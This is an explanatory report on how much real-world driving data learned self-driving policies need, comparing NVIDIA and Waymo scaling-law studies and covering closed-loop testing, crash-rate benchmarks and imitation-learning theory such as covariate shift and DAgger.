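# How much real-world data learned driving policies need before their failures become predictable and safe

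## What is a learned driving policy, and what would make its failures predictable?

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving car that turns what the car perceives into steering, braking and acceleration, many times a second. Engineers used to write most of it by hand, as rules about gaps, speeds and rights of way. A learned policy instead uses a neural network trained on recorded human driving or through practice in simulation. Nobody can tell from the network's internal numbers what it will do at a junction unlike any in its training, so the people who build, license or ride in these cars need another way to know how often it will fail, in what ways, and how badly.

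Older driving systems split the job into modules. A perception module finds the cars, people and lanes in the sensor data, a prediction module estimates where everyone will go next, and a planning module picks a path through them. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu et al., 2025), an NVIDIA-led study, lists the usual complaints that information gets lost between modules and that small errors in one grow in the next. An end-to-end system replaces the modules with a single network. The study's network takes images from three cameras, the car's current speed, acceleration and jerk, and a navigation command such as an upcoming turn. It outputs fifteen points that mark where the car should be over the next three seconds. In the study's simulator, a conventional rule-based controller converts those points into control commands, so "end-to-end" here does not include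 the final control step.

A policy can be learned without being end-to-end. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, describes a network that starts from the output of a perception system: the positions and speeds of road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. The network uses five seconds of this history to forecast eleven seconds of movement for eight road users jointly, one of which can be the self-driving car. Hybrid designs keep recognisable modules but train them together. When a modular system hits a pedestrian, an engineer investigating the crash can check whether the perception output contained that pedestrian. A pure end-to-end network has no such intermediate record, and Naumann and colleagues acknowledge that critics have faulted end-to-end designs on interpretability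 and safety.

### Training and testing

Imitation learning treats recorded human driving as the right answer. For each moment in the log the network receives the scene and produces a path or a next move, and training adjusts its weights to shrink the gap between that output and what the human did. In the Waymo study the moves come from a fixed vocabulary of small displacements, much as a language model picks its next word from a list. The network gives a probability to a whole sequence of moves:

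$$P(m_1, m_2, \dots, m_T \mid s) = P(m_1 \mid s)\; P(m_2 \mid m_1, s) \cdots P(m_T \mid m_1, \dots, m_{T-1}, s)$$

Here $s$ is the scene and $m_t$ denotes the moves of all the modelled road users at step $t$, so each factor is the probability of one step's moves given the scene and every earlier move. Training raises the probability of the moves that were recorded. During training, the network predicts each step from the recorded earlier moves, which is called teacher forcing. On the road there is no recording, so each decision builds on the policy's own earlier decisions.

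Reinforcement learning trains a policy without recorded examples of the correct action. The policy drives, a scoring rule rewards progress and penalises things like collisions and harsh braking, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. The policy makes a very large number of mistakes as it learns, so engineers train it mostly in simulation. This still depends indirectly on real data, because the training isn't worth much unless the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

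Driving policies are tested in two ways. An open-loop test replays a log and measures how far the policy's planned path lies from the human's. The policy never moves the car, so a plan that drifts half a metre towards the kerb adds half a metre to the measured error and has no further effect. In a closed-loop test the policy drives, in simulation or on a road, and its next decision starts from that half-metre drift. Open-loop scores can overstate how well a policy drives. Naumann and colleagues kept the car's past movement out of the inputs because a model can predict so much of the future path from it that it scores well while making little use of the images. For closed-loop tests they report the mean distance between failures, which is much closer to what a passenger would want to know. Baniodeh and colleagues note a common view in the field that open-loop and closed-loop results do not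 agree. Scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating error to the amount of data, can help to check how far that holds.

### Where the system drives, and who is responsible

How well a policy drives depends on the conditions it drives in. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers design it for, such as roads, speeds and weather. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft of one of those regulations required manufacturers to describe conditions including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic, according to the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

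A design domain describes where a system is meant to work, but the training data may cover that domain very unevenly. Naumann and colleagues assembled over 8,000 hours of driving from more than ten countries, a dataset far larger than most public ones. About 400 of those hours, or 5%, were on snow or ice. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the selected data and lane changes only 3%.

The other distinction is how much of the driving a human still does or supervises. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016, defines six levels of automation, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). The levels are based on the "dynamic driving task", which ANSI (2018), the American standards body, quotes as "all of the real-time operational and tactical functions required to operate a vehicle". Up to Level 2, the system does part of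 that task and a human has to supervise and do the rest. From Level 3, the system performs the whole task while it is engaged, although at Level 3 it may still prompt a human to take over. This report uses "driverless miles" to mean miles with no human at the wheel or supervising in the car.

A company can run the same policy with or without human supervision. If a human is supervising, a policy error leads to a crash only when the human also fails to catch it. Otherwise, the error has to be survivable, or another part of the system has to deal with it.

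### How rare the worst failures are

About one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. The newest official figure is 1.02, for January to June 2026, from *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published that November by NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. The rate is usually lower in the first half of the year. In 2025 it was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two, so a fairer figure for a full year is the 1.10 in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Both 1.02 and 1.10 are projections that the agency will revise. The best-known calculation about self-driving safety, in Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, used 1.09, based on the 32,719 deaths of 2013. That rate is close to the current one only by coincidence,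 since the rate rose to 1.38 in 2021 before falling again.

These are averages over all vehicles, including motorcycles, and all roads and drivers. The 2025 state estimates range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, with California at 1.11 and Arizona at 1.50. A fair human benchmark for a fleet therefore has to reflect the places and types of road where it drives, and the national figure gives only a sense of scale.

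Kalra and Paddock imagine a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year and, at the 2025 human rate, have one death roughly every four years. The training data in the Waymo study covers 5.6 million miles. Average American driving over that distance would produce about 0.06 deaths and, at the 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock give, around eleven reported crashes. The dataset very probably contains no fatal crash, so a policy that imitates it has to learn to avoid deadly crashes almost entirely from trips on which nobody died.

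### Two meanings of "enough data"

People who ask whether a company has enough data may mean enough miles to train a driving policy, or enough evidence that the trained policy is safe. A mile can count towards one and not the other.

Human safety drivers drove all 5.6 million miles in the Waymo training set; Baniodeh and colleagues used no autonomous miles. The human-driven miles may be excellent for training, but they are not evidence of the policy's safety, because the policy was not driving. By the end of 2025, Waymo had counted 170.7 million rider-only (driverless) miles, about thirty times the training set. All of these are evidence about how the cars perform, whether or not anyone ever trains on them.

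The confusion does the most damage with supervised miles, because the policy really is driving and the totals can get very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carmaker's customers drive a billion miles with a supervised system switched on, and five people die. Average human driving over that distance would kill about eleven, so the system looks about twice as safe. Now suppose the customers took over once every thousand miles, or a million times in all. If one in a million of those takeovers prevented a death, the same policy without supervision would have been involved in about six deaths, still well below the human figure. If one in ten thousand did, the total would be about 105, nearly ten times the human figure. The mileage and crash record are the same in both cases, so they can't show how many takeovers prevented a death.

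The same billion miles could be excellent training data. Each of the million takeovers marks a place where a human disagreed with the policy, and comes with a recording of what the human did instead.

Developers can partly remedy this by analysing a takeover afterwards to work out what the car would have done without it, as Kalra and Paddock point out. But the answer depends on a model of how the car and everyone around it would have behaved, and the evidence is no better than that model. The analysis also requires access to the takeover data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurers' road-safety institute IIHS, notes that American companies must report crashes but need not report their miles, or whether a human driver was involved in those miles. Outsiders therefore often cannot separate supervised miles from driverless ones to weigh them differently. If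 customers switch the system on mostly where driving is easy, a national average is also the wrong comparison.

### What there is to predict

In one sense, failures are predictable if a fleet's failure rate, the number of crashes or injuries per million miles, can be forecast. An insurer can forecast next year's claims quite well without knowing which customers will make them, and a fleet operator could forecast crashes in the same way. This requires data from many miles of driving and a future that resembles the past. A software update, a new city or a first winter can make the old rate a poor guide.

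Engineers and regulators also want to know what kinds of failure to expect, such as trouble with emergency vehicles or with lanes closed for construction. They can't learn this from a crash rate alone. One crash per million miles could be the same mistake repeated, in which case engineers can fix it or keep the cars away from the places where it happens. It could also be a hundred unrelated mistakes, each too rare to show up twice. The second case is known as the long tail problem, in which a great many situations are individually rare but together common. A developer can lower the overall crash rate for years and still be unable to predict what the next failure will be.

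Predictability can also mean foreseeing a single failure just before it happens, which matters to the people in and around the car. The three-second path in Naumann and colleagues' model covers about 110 feet at 25 miles per hour and 285 feet at 65. A warning within that distance has to come early enough to leave room to act. The monitor that gives the warning also has to raise few false alarms. If serious failures occur once in a million miles and the monitor raises a false alarm once in a thousand miles, there are a thousand false alarms for each serious failure.

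Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A fleet could have a low, well-measured crash rate even if every crash came as a surprise. A car with a good onboard monitor might repeatedly stop in time even if no one could list in advance what would trigger the monitor.

### What makes a failure safe

A predictable failure can still kill someone. A failure counts as safe only if the harm is small or the car reaches a controlled stop before the harm occurs.

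Most crashes are minor. For human drivers, Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one death for every 174 reported crashes, and many small crashes go unreported. This ratio reflects human speeding, drinking and inattention, and a machine that fails in other ways may have a different ratio, better or worse. A driverless fleet's minor crashes add up quickly, but dividing them by the human ratio is therefore not a reliable way to estimate its death rate.

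A controlled stop is meant to bring the system to a minimal risk condition, the stable and usually stopped state it should reach when it cannot continue safely. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous, and GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a May 2026 proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table of the UN text with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The more modest wording seems right to the extent that it implies only a reduction in risk, because a stopped car can still be somewhere quite dangerous, such as the middle lane of an unlit motorway rather than a wide shoulder.

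## How much better does driving get as training data grows?

A learned policy that fails less often has less need for a safe way to stop, and the usual way to reduce failures is to train it on more driving. Two company studies from 2025 measured how much this helps. In both, the policy's planned path came closer to the human's as training grew, though the gains kept shrinking. When the policy actually drove, Naumann and colleagues, working mainly at NVIDIA, found that it stopped improving quite early, while Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo found that it kept improving.

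### A power law with a floor

Both studies describe their results with the same kind of curve:

$$y = \text{floor} + b\,x^{c}$$

Here $y$ is the error and $x$ is the amount of data, or in Waymo's case the amount of computation. The term $b\,x^{c}$ is the part of the error that more data can remove, and the floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The exponent $c$ is negative and sets how fast the removable part shrinks. Each doubling of $x$ multiplies that part by $2^{c}$, regardless of the starting amount. With $c = -0.4$ the multiplier is 0.76, so a doubling removes about a quarter of the removable error, and halving that error takes almost six times the data. The constant $b$ is the size of the removable part at $x = 1$. Measuring the data in minutes instead of hours changes $b$ but not $c$.

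On a graph with logarithmic axes, error falls in a straight line as training data grows, unless it has a floor, in which case the line bends and levels off. Without a floor, enough data could push the error as close to zero as anyone likes. The bend is hard to see while the error that more data can remove is still large, so researchers who stop an experiment early can miss it.

The formula is common in machine learning. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fits it to models that generate driving video, so $y$ measures the quality of the video model, not driving performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such curves are empirical regularities and may break down beyond the range researchers have tested.

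### NVIDIA's experiment with 16 to 8,192 hours

Naumann and colleagues trained the same network on ten datasets, each containing the previous one and doubling its size. Most of their results come from the simplest version of the network, which uses only the front camera and a small image-processing component (ResNet-18, with 11.2 million parameters). Their main measure is final displacement error, the distance between where the policy would put the car after three seconds and where the human driver put it.

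A network can score well on a street only because it has seen that street before. To prevent this, the researchers divided the map into cells about 50 metres across and grouped all drives that shared a cell or were linked by a chain of drives with shared cells. They put each group entirely into the training, validation or test data, so the test roads were new to the network.

The last doubling of training data, from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, reduced the average final error by 2.4 centimetres, from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. At 16 hours, the error was about 1.57 metres, estimated from the fitted curve.

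These averages mostly reflect lane keeping. With all 8,192 hours of data, the error was 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 for lane changes and 1.73 for turns. The fitted exponent was −0.413 for lane keeping and −0.348 for lane changes, so error fell more slowly for lane changes as data grew. The rarity of lane changes in the data can't fully explain this, because if their share is about the same at every dataset size, rarity affects $b$ but not the exponent $c$. Turns followed a different formula, $\beta(1/x + \gamma)^{c}$, whose exponent of 0.110 isn't comparable with the other two.

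Naumann and colleagues also tested whether such curves can predict performance on larger datasets. They fitted four candidate formulas to the datasets of up to 512 hours and compared their predictions at 1,024 and 2,048 hours. The power law with a floor did best for driving as a whole. They then refitted it to all the datasets up to 2,048 hours and estimated how much data would reduce the error to 0.912 metres. The estimate was 4,793 hours, but the network had needed 8,192, or 71% more. The estimate for turns was even lower, at 2,789 hours, while the estimate for lane changes was too high, at 10,000.

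The curve was off by 71% when used to estimate the hours of data needed, but it predicts the error at a given number of hours quite well. With the parameters in the paper's appendix, it predicts an error of 0.895 metres at 8,192 hours, less than two centimetres from the actual value. The curve is nearly flat by then, so a small mistake in the error becomes a large mistake in the hours. This is a problem for developers, who usually want to know how much data to collect for a given improvement.

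### What unlimited data would gain

With all ten datasets in the fit, and with the error at 16 hours set to 1, the NVIDIA curve for final displacement error is

$$y = 0.543 + 1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

where $x$ is in hours. At 8,192 hours, $x^{-0.396}$ is 0.0282, so the removable part is $1.358 \times 0.0282 = 0.038$ and the total is 0.581. Unlimited data would take away the 0.038 and leave 0.543. That is a reduction of about 6.6%, or six centimetres on an error of 91.

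| Reduction in final error | In centimetres | Further hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | about 4,000 |
| 3% | 2.7 | about 29,000 |
| 5% | 4.6 | about 273,000 |
| 6% | 5.5 | about 3.6 million |
| 7% | 6.4 | no amount is enough |

The first three rows are Naumann and colleagues' estimates, and the last two follow from their formula. They expect these numbers to be somewhat optimistic, because their earlier forecasts mostly were. A large company could easily collect 273,000 hours, and Waymo's training set is already bigger than that, but on this curve doing so would reduce the error by less than five centimetres.

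### Whether the floor belongs to the task, the model or the metric

Naumann and colleagues' other results suggest that much of the floor comes from the experiment rather than from a limit on how well a machine can drive.

The result depends partly on the metric. The study also measured the miss rate, which is the share of predictions that end more than two metres from the human's position. With the same network, training data and test roads, the fitted floor was 0.352 for the miss rate and 0.543 for final error. On the miss-rate curve, unlimited data would still cut misses by about 13%, twice the remaining gain in final error.

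Model size also matters. A larger image component (ResNet-50, with 24.3 million parameters) reached the small network's best score with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less. For lane changes it needed 78% less. The small network therefore left some of the useful information in the 8,192 hours unused, though the larger one might only approach the same floor sooner, not level off lower. The inputs were also limited, since the network can't measure the speed of the car ahead from a single image. Adding side cameras improved turns and lane changes by 4–5% in the 512-hour experiment but barely affected lane keeping.

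Much of the fitted floor, which corresponds to about 85 centimetres, could be harmless variation that no policy could predict and no passenger would notice. Two careful drivers on the same stretch of road won't follow exactly the same path at the same speed, and a car that follows the human's line just 1 km/h slower will be 83 centimetres behind after three seconds.

The estimated floor also depends on which datasets are included in the fit. The best fit to the first five datasets, up to 256 hours, had no floor. The floor was 0.79 metres with six datasets, 0.77 with seven, 0.81 with eight, and about 0.85 with all ten. The training schedule may also affect the estimate, because the network went through the 16-hour dataset twenty times and the largest one only twice.

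The 0.543 is the floor for a small network with one camera, scored by its distance from one human's path. These experiments can't separate how much the network, the camera setup and the scoring each contribute to that floor. The 6.6% is a forecast for the same combination, and a better network could improve much more with data from the same roads.

### Waymo's experiment with 447,000 hours

Baniodeh and colleagues had about 55 times as many hours of driving as the largest NVIDIA dataset, but only about 22 times the distance, because their cars averaged around 12.5 miles per hour. They also used a different horizontal axis, compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Compute is roughly proportional to model size times the number of training examples.

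With a fixed amount of compute, engineers can train a large model on few examples or a small one on many. To find the best balance, Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, at seven levels of compute. At each level, error was lowest for a model of intermediate size. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.63 (±0.08), and the best number of examples grew as compute to the power 0.44 (±0.06). With ten times the compute, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and uses about 2.8 times as many examples.

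The best driving models were about fifty times smaller than the best language model for the same compute, so they used far more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most recorded driving is uneventful. If a log is mostly driving straight ahead, a model needs a lot of it to get enough examples of anything else.

This study measures error as cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the moves people actually made. The loss fell as compute grew, and again a power law with a constant fitted clearly better than one without. Baniodeh and colleagues don't claim to know where the constant comes from. It could come from the real unpredictability of human driving, the limited dataset, or the simplified description of the scene that the model receives. Another possible cause is overlap between examples. Each example covers 16 seconds,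 and the next one from the same recording starts 1.5 seconds later, so the two share 14.5 seconds. The 541 million examples therefore contain much less independent experience than the same number of non-overlapping examples would.

After a short extra round of training to follow a given route, each policy drove a simulated car for 30 seconds. It sampled 128 possible futures and chose the one closest on average to all the others, with a bonus for making progress. It followed that plan for a tenth of a second, then sampled again. Some of the surrounding road users followed recorded movements, and others were controlled by learned models that could react.

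A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Baniodeh and colleagues adjusted the progress bonus so that all the policies were about equally assertive. Otherwise, a less assertive policy might have avoided collisions by hanging back, which would have distorted the comparison. The number of failures fell toward a constant as compute grew. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of compute is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

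This is the best evidence that scale improves driving, not just prediction. Its weakness is that it counts waiting at a junction for much longer than the human did as a failure, equal to hitting someone. The total number of failures could therefore fall because the policies got better at matching human pace, with little change in collisions.

Baniodeh and colleagues also asked whether a policy can learn from the drivers around it. They trained models only on the movements of other road users, without the recording car's path, and tested how well the models predicted that car's moves. The models did reasonably well and improved with compute along a similar curve. To reach the same loss, they needed ten miles of data without the recording car's path for every two to three miles with it. This could make it cheaper to prepare a policy for a new city, where a company has few demonstrations of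 its own. But the recordings all came from Waymo's own cars and sensors, so nobody knows yet whether footage from other sources would help as much. The study also tested these models only on prediction, not on driving.

### Why the two studies disagree about driving

For their closed-loop test, Naumann and colleagues ran their policies in a simulator on two motorway scenarios with very little traffic, where the policy mainly had to stay in its lane. They measured how far the car got before leaving the drivable area. The distance grew with training data up to 256 hours and then stayed at about one kilometre, or 36 seconds of driving at 100 km/h. The open-loop error kept falling over the same range of data.

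| | Naumann and colleagues | Baniodeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Camera images from one moment | Five seconds of output from a perception system |
| Output | One path | Probabilities of moves, sampled 128 times |
| Horizontal axis | Hours of data | Compute, with model and data growing together |
| Simulator | Rendered images of two quiet motorway scenarios | Varied scenarios with replayed and simulated road users |
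| Failure | Leaving the drivable area | Too much progress, too little, or a collision |
| Result | Flat after 256 hours | Fewer failures with more compute |

One likely reason for the difference is that the NVIDIA network learned from photographs of real roads but was tested on computer-generated images. Waymo's policy uses positions and speeds, which a simulator can supply without generating images. Naumann and colleagues altered the training images to make the NVIDIA network less sensitive to this change. That didn't help, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

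The length of the test probably matters as well. At the average speed of Waymo's training data, a 30-second run covers about 170 metres. A policy that drifts off the road once per kilometre would get through most runs of that length. On a longer drive, small errors take the car into positions missing from the training data, where its next errors are larger. Naumann and colleagues attribute part of their plateau to this effect, called covariate shift.

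Model size is a less convincing explanation. Waymo's models did grow along with the data, but NVIDIA's plateau remained when Naumann and colleagues enlarged the part of the network that plans the path, so adding parameters alone wasn't enough in their setup.

The two groups also disagree about what an earlier study found. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) used about 30,000 hours of driving and a network with camera and lidar inputs. Naumann and colleagues cite this work as an earlier case of a closed-loop plateau, while Baniodeh and colleagues describe it as a power law in both open and closed loop. Zheng and colleagues report a power law in open loop, with an exponent of −0.188 and no floor, and say that closed-loop results don't follow one. In their simulator, navigation and efficiency scores kept rising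 with more data. Safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations (roughly 1,500 to 5,000 hours). Naumann and colleagues' description is therefore closer, though "plateau" is a bit strong for gains that slowed but continued. The closed-loop test used only 100 scenarios, against 1,300 in open loop, and the two sets were not fully matched.

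Work from 2026 suggests that open-loop error can predict closed-loop driving fairly well within one family of models but poorly between families. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for different driving systems on two benchmarks. The system with the smallest path error, 0.73 metres, had the second-worst closed-loop score of seven, while the system with the best score had an error of 0.92 metres. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score. The seven pairs of numbers in the paper give −0.14, but with so few systems neither value differs reliably from zero.

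Open-loop scores matched closed-loop driving much better when they were based on collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress than when they measured the planned path's distance from the human's. Across eight systems, the rank correlation between the combined score and closed-loop driving was 0.90. Progress alone gave 0.83. Collisions alone gave only 0.45, partly because nearly all the systems already scored about 98% or better on that check. The closed-loop benchmark also penalises slow driving, which makes progress look like a better predictor of good driving than it would be for a passenger who cares mostly about safety.

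Wang and colleagues conclude that Waymo's result holds within a single architecture, and Baniodeh and colleagues say much the same about their own work. Baniodeh's team kept the design fixed and changed only the scale, whereas the studies that found no link compared designs that differed in many ways.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that simple imitation-trained policies had fewer collisions and road departures with more data, but the improvement levelled off after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours. Larger models can still help. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) lists two versions of an NVIDIA driving model, with 0.5 and 10 billion parameters, that score 0.35 and 0.72 in a simulator built from real recordings. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes the NVIDIA model, the score is the average number of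 kilometres between road departures or close encounters. If nothing else important differed between the versions, having twenty times the parameters roughly doubled that distance.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also reports a small test with a real car on a closed track, in which a pedestrian dummy emerged in front of the car. The original policy got past without the safety driver having to brake in one run out of five. It did so in four out of five after further open-loop training, and in two out of five after further closed-loop training. Five runs are too few to rank the two methods, but open-loop training can still be useful even though open-loop scores can mislead.

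These results give Waymo's finding limited support. A developer who keeps one design and scales it up can reasonably expect some improvement in closed-loop driving, at least for a while, but can't assume that a rival design with a lower path error drives better. Besides adding hours of data, developers can choose the data more carefully or change what the model learns to predict. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that beat other selection methods with up to 80% less data. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains from added data when the model also learns to predict future images.

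### Why neither curve gives crashes per mile

Average path error is barely affected by rare disasters. If, once in every million predictions, the NVIDIA policy planned a path ending 30 metres from where the human went, the average error would rise by 0.03 millimetres, too little to see on any of the curves. But at ten predictions a second, the policy makes a million predictions in only 28 hours of driving. At the dataset's average speed, it would make an error this large roughly every 850 miles.

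The test data contains too little driving to correct for this. Naumann and colleagues aimed to keep 2% of their data, about 5,000 miles, for testing. At Kalra and Paddock's crash rate for human drivers, that distance would include about 0.01 reported crashes.

Waymo's failure count comes closer, since it includes collisions. But Baniodeh and colleagues picked the scenarios to be interesting and diverse, so the proportion that fail isn't a rate for ordinary driving. To get such a rate, someone would need to calculate

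$$\text{crashes per mile} = \sum_k r_k\,p_k$$

where $r_k$ is how many times per mile the car meets situation $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability that it crashes in that situation. A simulator can estimate $p_k$, if the simulated road users behave realistically. The frequencies $r_k$ have to come from real roads, and for the rarest situations it takes an enormous number of miles to measure them. Waymo's count mixes the $p_k$ of many situations together, adds the runs in which the car was merely too fast or too slow, and contains no information about $r_k$.

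If crashes fell along a power law with NVIDIA's exponent of −0.396 and no floor, cutting them to a tenth would take $10^{1/0.396}$, or about 335, times as much data. Starting from 8,192 hours, that is about 2.7 million hours. Neither study tested this assumption. Even if it holds, the calculation gives only a relative reduction, so the developer would still have to measure how often the policy crashed with the original 8,192 hours.

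## Why does a policy trained on good driving still fail?

Recorded trips show a policy what good drivers do in the situations they encounter. The policy's own errors lead it into other situations. This is called covariate shift, and Naumann and colleagues blamed it for part of their plateau. Learning theorists have worked out how much harm this shift can do.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a trip consists of $T$ decisions, and each step of bad driving adds a penalty of at most 1. On recorded human trips, the policy's action differs from the human's with average probability $\varepsilon$ per decision.

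Until its first mistake, the policy meets the same mix of situations as the human. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the policy's error rate at that step of the recorded trips. After the mistake, the car may be somewhere that no recording covers. In the worst case it drives badly for the rest of the trip, which costs at most $T - t + 1$ including the mistake itself. Multiplying the chance by the cost and adding up all the steps gives

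$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

If the error rate is the same at every step, the first sum is about half of $T^2\varepsilon$. With ten decisions a second and one error per million decisions, a ten-minute trip has an expected 0.006 errors and, in the worst case, 18 steps of bad driving. An hour's trip has six times as many expected errors, 0.036, but 36 times as many bad steps in the worst case, 648.

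Ross and Bagnell proved the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that the cost does grow this fast in some problems. Most driving is more forgiving. A car that drifts half a metre on a wide road often drifts back, and the derivation does not account for such recoveries.

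### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Engineers first train a policy on an expert's recordings, then let the policy drive and record every situation it gets into. An expert labels each situation with the right action. The engineers add these examples to the existing data, retrain the policy on all of it, and repeat the process. The training data gradually gains examples of how to recover from the policy's own errors.

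The guarantee for DAgger is

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + \text{a constant}$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error any single policy could achieve on the situations gathered over $N$ rounds. The factor $u$ is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For a slow drift within a lane, $u$ is small, because a good driver corrects it within a few seconds. If the car has just pulled out in front of a lorry, the expert may be unable to help, and $u$ can be as large as $T$. DAgger therefore helps much more with drift than with sudden, irreversible mistakes. The guarantee also needs a number of rounds that grows roughly with $uT$. For an hour's driving, that means at least tens of thousands of rounds, far more than anyone would run.

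The method needs a policy that is still making mistakes and an expert to label them, which is hard to arrange on a public road. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing video game, among other tasks. Customer takeovers are only a partial substitute, because they don't show what the policy should have done in the seconds before the customer took over.

Recent versions mostly run in simulation. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) improved the closed-loop driving of SimLingo, a policy built on a vision-language model, especially on long routes and in unfamiliar conditions. It relies on the CARLA driving simulator to render what the policy would have seen, which limits its use with real recordings. *OPTED* (2026) tries to reduce the computation needed to render those images by using a teacher that doesn't need them. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), a method for predicting road users' movements, avoids manual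 labelling. It lets the model's simulated path drift, then trains the model to return to the path the recorded road user took.

### When the quadratic bound applies

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation learning, also known as behaviour cloning, doesn't always need far more data than DAgger on long tasks. For years, people had usually taken the $T^2$ result to mean that it does.

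Let $p$ be the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once during a trip. The extra cost is then at most $T p$. The older analysis knew only the average error per step, so it had to allow for $p$ being as large as $T\varepsilon$, which brings back $T^2\varepsilon$. Foster and colleagues bound $p$ directly. They assume training with the log loss, another name for the cross-entropy loss in Waymo's study. Adding this loss over a trip gives the log loss of the trip as a whole, because the probability of a trip is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

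$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \frac{8\,T\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded trips and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies that the training could produce. A task twice as long now needs only twice as many trips. Under these assumptions, no online method, DAgger included, can do better across the board, although Foster and colleagues expect online corrections to help in many practical cases.

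The result holds only if the policy shares its parameters across all the steps of a trip, as driving networks normally do, and the set of possible policies contains the expert. Foster and colleagues met the second condition in their experiments by giving the imitator the same architecture as the expert. A human driver turns her head, hears sirens and remembers the road from yesterday, so a network with three cameras probably can't reproduce her exactly. The $T^2$ growth can then return, depending on how one measures the mismatch. It can also return if the expert acts differently in the same situation, as people do, unless each single action has limited consequences.

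Waymo's policies, which choose from a fixed vocabulary of moves, come closer to these conditions than NVIDIA's, which output coordinates. Measuring whether a policy disagrees with the human at least once is useful only if the two can agree exactly. A policy with continuous outputs that steers at 2.01 degrees when the human steered at 2.00 has already disagreed, so $p$ is practically 1 and the bound is useless.

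Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed problems in which the worst-case error grows exponentially with the task length $T$, much faster than $T^2$, even though the system naturally damps small disturbances. The recordings in these problems fit two systems that respond differently to the controls. A smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert well enough will destabilise one of them, and you can't tell from the recordings which one is real.

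These are constructed problems, and driving may not resemble them. Foster and colleagues saw no growth with task length in a simulated walking task with continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues found that plain imitation works if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, and that more complex policies can avoid the exponential growth. One such policy commits to several actions at once, an approach that *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also studies. But at ten actions a second, a car committed to eight of them drives for 0.8 seconds without reacting to anything new, or about nine metres at 25 miles per hour.

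### Learning the wrong reason for the right action

Some policies fail because they have learned to respond to the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking very accurately from the light. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so nothing triggers it to start braking. If engineers cover the dashboard during training, the network has to learn to respond to the road instead, such as by braking when it sees a pedestrian.

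Testing the network on more recordings won't reveal the problem, because the light comes on with braking in those too. De Haan and colleagues showed this with simple control tasks and video games. They trained otherwise identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action as an extra input. In Pong, the extra input improved predictions on unseen recordings but made the actual play worse. Across the tasks, networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them.

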